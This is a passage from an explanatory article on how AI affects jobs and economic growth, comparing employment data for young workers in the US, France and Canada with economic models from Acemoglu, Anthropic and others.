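| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half. With all three adjustments, the range of plausible values runs from a lag of about 19 points to a small lead, which includes zero. AI could still have contributed. Language models are good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. The researchers also found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree.

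Their best evidence that AI caused the declines comes from ranking occupations by how people use Claude. Young workers' employment was weaker in occupations where more of that use was automation. For workers over 40, employment was slightly stronger in occupations with more augmentation. Interest rates and remote work can't easily explain this pattern, but it relies on Anthropic's classification of conversations, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

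Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, doesn't accept that AI is to blame. In a January 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG 2026), he and his co-author Iscenko agreed that young workers in these fields were struggling, but called the diagnosis that AI was the cause, based on an earlier version of the Stanford data, "flawed". One problem with blaming AI is that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

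In their summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they call the results descriptive and note that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. I expect AI accounts for some of the gap, but the 19% is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate.

### France and Canada

The French evidence looks much like the American. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work than in other occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not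 differ significantly from that at other firms.

Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring in French office jobs, and observed that jobs that are easier to do from home are also easier to automate. Here too, the possible causes are hard to separate, because employers who find beginners hard to train remotely would hire fewer of them for many of the same jobs as employers who give the work to AI.

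Statistics Canada, by contrast, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, using labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026. According to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the larger fall in the second group.

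In coding-intensive jobs, hiring did fall further, from 2.5% to 1.9%. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author, pointed out that the rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021 and that firms may have hired too many people then. He also mentioned US tariffs and swings in immigration, which make it hard to isolate AI's effect in Canada. The 15-to-29 age group includes teenagers working in shops and people with several years of experience, so it could hide a problem confined to new graduates.

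### What economists say to Amodei

A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) that explicitly addressed Amodei's forecast described AI's effect on productivity as mixed but generally positive and its adoption by firms as uneven. It called the early evidence "hardly the last word". Similarly, most of the economists quoted here see no mass displacement but don't claim that it won't come.

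Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, worries more about complacency. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did in his time. He thought AI directed by senior economists could have done 95% of his own work as a junior staffer there in the 1990s. He didn't think it could have replaced him as chair, because that job was mostly meetings, testimony and briefing the president.

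Furman offered this as a thought experiment with almost no data, and many former colleagues disliked it. Still, it shows how Amodei could be right about entry-level work in some offices without being right about unemployment. It also raises the problem of where future chairs would come from if nobody did the junior job first.

### How the forecast and the findings can both stand

McCrory's prediction runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030, so both could turn out to be right. The evidence has already ruled out the fastest version of Amodei's forecast, in which the losses would have arrived by May 2026. The slower versions remain possible, partly because Axios described a sequence in which employers would first stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and only later replace existing staff. Weak hiring with few layoffs fits the start of that sequence, but it doesn't confirm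 the forecast because it also fits an ordinary slow labour market.

The forecast gets harder to meet as time passes. Unemployment would have to rise about 1.7 percentage points a year to go from 4% in November 2026 to 10% by May 2030. If the rate were still 4% at the end of 2028, it would have to rise six points in 17 months. It took 22 months to rise five points in the Great Recession.

Several kinds of data could distinguish between the two views well before then. The most useful is probably employment by age and exposure to AI, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks monthly using ADP's records. If Amodei is right, the gap should spread to older workers. People aged 26 to 30 show a faint sign of this. Their employment growth lagged by 6.4 points in the second most exposed group of occupations, but the lag in the most exposed group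 was smaller and not statistically significant. If the pandemic and a weak economy caused the gap, it should narrow as hiring recovers.

Layoffs would be better evidence than hiring, because a general hiring freeze hits beginners hardest whatever its cause. In the ADP data, departures among young workers have fallen at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. A sustained rise in layoffs only in exposed jobs, at firms whose output was still growing, would be strong evidence for Amodei's warning.

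## How much economic growth do the labs expect from AI?

When Dario Amodei warned about jobs in May 2025, he imagined an economy growing by 10% a year with mass unemployment. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects AI to raise US GDP by a total of only 1.1% to 1.6% over a decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Anthropic's economists have published scenarios ranging from close to Acemoglu's figure to well beyond Amodei's, and they decline to say which is most likely. OpenAI's economists have talked more about hours saved than about GDP.

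### Acemoglu's arithmetic

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) relies on Hulten's theorem. It implies that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises by roughly the share of the economy's tasks affected times the average cost saving on each.

He based the share of tasks on the 2023 exposure ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, which put about 20% of US work within AI's reach. A study of computer vision suggested that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of such tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of tasks. He estimated a 27% cut in labour costs by averaging the results of experiments on writing and customer service. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%,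 his upper estimate of the TFP gain over ten years. GDP rises by more than TFP because businesses also invest in extra equipment.

Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones. After adjusting for that, he put the figure below 0.53%.

His inputs describe AI as it was in 2023, and the 23% comes from systems that interpret images, not from language models. He also left out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific research, because he didn't expect discoveries to add much to growth within ten years. The formula therefore excludes the main reason for optimism among people who expect AI to transform research.

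### How Anthropic's model works

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same formula. Its five authors include Peter McCrory and the growth economist Charles Jones. The paper works out what the US economy would look like at the start of 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme assumptions about AI.

The team first estimated the share of people's tasks that AI performs by multiplying the share it can affect by how often people use it for those tasks. For mid-2026 they put the first number at 14%, the average observed exposure in the Anthropic Economic Index data. They put the second at 10%, because Census Bureau surveys found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, but those firms use it for only some of their work. AI therefore performs about 1.4% of tasks today. By 2030 it performs 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% in the modest scenario, 0.3 × 0.4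 = 12% in the substantial one and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% in the extreme one.

In the substantial scenario, AI raises productivity by 57% on each task done with it, or 0.45 in natural logarithms. The model applies AI only to work that people were doing, and workers receive about 60% of national income, so the gain in TFP is roughly 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3%.

How much of this reaches workers depends partly on automation. When AI fully automates a task, the whole wage for that task goes to the owners of capital, however small the cost saving. New tasks for people can offset some of the loss. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of tasks and automates 90% of those, or 27% of all tasks, and no new tasks appear. Cutting a 60% labour share by 27% leaves about 44%, close to the model's 45.2%. In the modest scenario, AI performs 4% of tasks and automates half of those, and new tasks make up for half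 of the automated ones. Workers lose a net 1% of their tasks, and the labour share falls to 59.4%.

The supply of capital matters too. Given enough time, companies can build all the data centres they want, and competition passes the gains on to workers. But over just a few years, capital is scarce, so its owners can charge more for it. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the price of renting capital increases its supply by 3%.

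Finally, people have to change jobs. The model divides workers into those in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up 62% of the total, and all others, whose work AI doesn't directly affect. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs look for work in both groups but are at a disadvantage in the other one, since a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. Unemployment rises because of this slow movement between groups and because cognitive wages fall only gradually, so employers lay people off in the meantime.

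| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
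| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. AI performs 4% of tasks, compared with his 4.6%, TFP rises by 0.7%, compared with his 0.66%, and GDP ends up at the top of his range. The main difference is that Anthropic's scenario reaches these results by 2030, while his takes ten years. Korinek and colleagues compare the substantial scenario to forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023, such as the Goldman Sachs estimate of 1.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year.

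An economist could accept most of Acemoglu's method and still get a GDP gain of 32%, just by assuming that AI does more work and does it better. Most of the dispute is about those two inputs, which researchers can measure over time.

In the substantial scenario, roughly five of the eight percentage points of extra GDP come from additional capital, but nobody has a good measurement of how fast the supply of capital would respond to a higher rental price. In the extreme scenario, if a 1% rise in the rental price brought only 1% more capital, GDP would be 21% higher than without AI, instead of 32%, and the average wage would be 9% lower. If capital were available without limit at today's price, GDP would be 43% higher and the average wage 30% higher. Knowing exactly how capable AI will be in 2030 therefore wouldn't be enough to predict whether the average worker would gain.

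With the standard assumption about capital, total pay in the extreme scenario is about what it would have been without AI, because workers receive 45.2% of an economy a third larger, which is close to 60% of the original one. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Workers outside cognitive jobs gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income to its level without AI. They point out that transfers this large have no precedent as a response to technological change.

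Only the extreme scenario reaches the unemployment rates in Amodei's warning, and the rate there depends heavily on how quickly wages for cognitive work adjust. If they barely adjusted, overall unemployment would be 15.2%. If they adjusted at once, unemployment would be 3.1%, but those wages would be 42% lower than without AI. A low unemployment rate in 2030 would therefore not by itself show that office workers had escaped harm.

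The team assigns no probabilities to the three scenarios and writes that none can yet be ruled out. The scenarios differ little before 2028, so all three are compatible with McCrory's prediction that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment by July 2027.

### What the reviewers objected to

Anthropic showed a draft to outside economists, including Acemoglu, David Autor and the former OpenAI economist Tom Cunningham, but didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web version of the model, several reviewers said that AI might raise the returns to capital and that wages in exposed occupations might diverge from wages elsewhere. The team added both effects.

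Other objections remain open, including some reviewers' doubt that exposed occupations would shrink at all. They must shrink in the model because it assumes a demand elasticity of only 0.5 for each task in every scenario. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates fall both below and above 1.

Reviewers also noted that the model doesn't follow individuals. In the model, a laid-off manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, whereas in studies, displaced workers who find new jobs typically take pay cuts of 10% to 20%. The model therefore understates how much displaced workers lose.

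Several reviewers thought the team had underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model includes research, but even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI, because research still needs laboratories and other physical work, and discoveries take years to accumulate. This partly supports Acemoglu's decision to ignore research over a short period. However, the team also assumed that better research doesn't lead to better AI, which rules out the runaway growth that some of its members have modelled elsewhere. They call their result "likely a lower bound". They include any gains from self-improving AI in the assumed productivity of each task, so the extreme scenario shows what such AI might do to the economy but not how likely it is.

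Some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

The model also leaves out robots, recessions, financial crises, catastrophes and any response from government. The team stops at 2030 largely because robots could matter a great deal after that. Leaving out recessions probably makes the extreme scenario too mild, since people who lose their jobs spend less and other businesses then cut staff, though a government or central bank would presumably try to counter this. Anthropic accepts that many of the criticisms are real limitations and plans to address them in later versions.

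### What the public expects

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for the project. It asked them when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation, but it didn't ask for a GDP forecast.

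The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. When Korinek and colleagues ran individual answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6% above the path without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's website rounds these to 10% and about 5%. For the middle half of respondents, the modeled GDP gain ranged from 3% to 19%.

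These results come from 3,259 people. Some respondents were randomly assigned questions about 2027 instead of 2030, and the model could include only people who gave usable answers to all five questions.

Cognitive workers' answers about the eight tasks implied that AI could handle 71% of knowledge work by 2030, but when asked about their own jobs, the median cognitive worker expected AI to match them on tasks that fill only 27% of their hours. If the model uses 27% instead of 71%, AI could affect about 17% of all tasks, less than in the modest scenario. It is hard to say which answer is better, because people know their own jobs well but may be reluctant to think of themselves as replaceable.

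### Estimates from hours saved

Before building the model, Anthropic tried a more direct method. In November 2025, it had Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional alone and how long it took with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and that AI saved 80% of the time. The researchers weighted each task by its share of US wages. They assumed that AI wouldn't speed up tasks missing from the data, and that the whole economy would adopt AI over ten years. On these assumptions, they estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, roughly doubling the recent rate.

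This corresponds to total factor productivity growth of about 1.1% a year, or roughly 16 times Acemoglu's estimate over a decade. Both estimates use the same theorem, and most of the difference comes from the saving per task. Claude's 80% saving means that people work five times as fast, while the experiments Acemoglu used found a saving of 27%.

Claude's estimates of time saved could not account for the time people spent checking or fixing its work after the conversation ended. Anthropic acknowledged this and noted that randomised trials had mostly found savings between 14% and 56%, though some found that AI slowed people down. It also tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with known durations. The correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, which is respectable but covers only one kind of work. The calculation also assumed that AI would not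 improve for ten years, which could make the result too low. TIME advised readers to take the numbers with "a large pinch of salt." McCrory told the magazine that in models like the one Anthropic used, labour productivity growth would typically equal GDP growth if the supply of labour stayed fixed.

In January 2026, Appel and colleagues accounted for Claude's failures by multiplying each time saving by its success rate. This cut the estimated gain from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. They then accounted for tasks that AI doesn't speed up, which can limit the gain from those it does. A teacher who plans lessons faster, for example, still spends as long in the classroom. With both adjustments, the estimate fell to 0.8 points for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API. Even 0.6 points a year implies a TFP gain over a decade more than five times as large as Acemoglu's estimate.

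A footnote in their report shows that the starting figure depends heavily on how common a task must be to count. For the larger sample of a million conversations, the researchers chose a cut-off that reproduced the earlier 1.8 points. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations would have given about 5 points a year. The January figures are therefore useful for showing how much failures and bottlenecks matter, but they don't confirm the original estimate.

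The 2026 scenarios instead rely on trials and evidence from leading firms. They start with a gain per task about a quarter of what Claude had estimated, so Anthropic's economists have in effect lowered their own earlier number.

OpenAI has made its case mostly through examples. OpenAI (2025) said that ChatGPT saved teachers nearly six hours a week and Pennsylvania state workers an average of 95 minutes a day on rote tasks. It also said AI would "expand the economic pie" even on economists' lower projections, but gave no growth forecast. Ninety-five minutes is a fifth of an eight-hour day, but saving that time raises output only if people use it for something else of value. Even then, the gain might not appear in GDP, because US statisticians value most government services, including public schools, at what they cost to provide.

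### Markets that don't exist yet

Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, expects more growth than Acemoglu does, but for a different reason. In the World Economic Forum's *AI-driven growth* (2024), he argued that the economy is full of "latent markets", where people want something that nobody supplies or could supply something that nobody yet buys, and that AI can open many of them. For example, a novel in a language with few speakers might find readers abroad if translating it cost a tenth as much.

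Acemoglu's estimate does leave out markets that don't exist yet, because Hulten's theorem weights each task by what people already spend on it. Anthropic's model leaves them out too. It includes new tasks, but these only return work to people and don't add new products to the economy. Missing markets are hard to quantify, so Curto Millet's argument is a reason to go above Acemoglu's figure, but it doesn't show how far. He also said that the gains would depend on sound policy. On the World Economic Forum's podcast, he described "green shoots of something deeply transformative" that had first appeared in studies of individual tasks and firms and were starting to show up in national data.

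### The chief executives and the economists' letter

The heads of the labs have made much larger claims, usually with fewer calculations to support them. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described 20% annual growth in the developing world as a "dream scenario". His 10% figure from May 2025 falls between Anthropic's substantial and extreme scenarios. Growth at that rate would double the economy in about seven years.

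Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that the world would be "getting so much richer so quickly" that it could consider policies that were never possible before. He gave no growth rate. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Guardian in August 2025 that AI's effect would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution's and perhaps ten times faster. This may be no more extreme than Amodei's figure, because British income per head grew by less than 1% a year for most of the Industrial Revolution, and ten times that is still below 10%.

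Many economists now take such possibilities seriously without endorsing the numbers. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the statement has four sentences. It warns that AI could become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It mentions large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards, and calls for institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

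People from the AI labs helped organise the letter and signed it, so it is not an independent check on what the labs say. Anthropic's Korinek organised it with Cunningham, Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal. According to Silicon Canals, the signatories included OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who all signed as individuals and not for their companies.

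Acemoglu also signed the letter. This doesn't contradict his estimate, because the letter describes what could happen and gives no growth rate. In his accompanying statement he wrote about the "urgent need to redirect AI" so that it benefits workers, a concern that doesn't depend on fast growth. His work with Pascual Restrepo describes "so-so" automation, which displaces people while saving little money. Anthropic's model can produce the same result. With heavy automation, no new tasks and scarce capital, GDP in 2030 is 7.2% higher than without AI, but total pay is lower.
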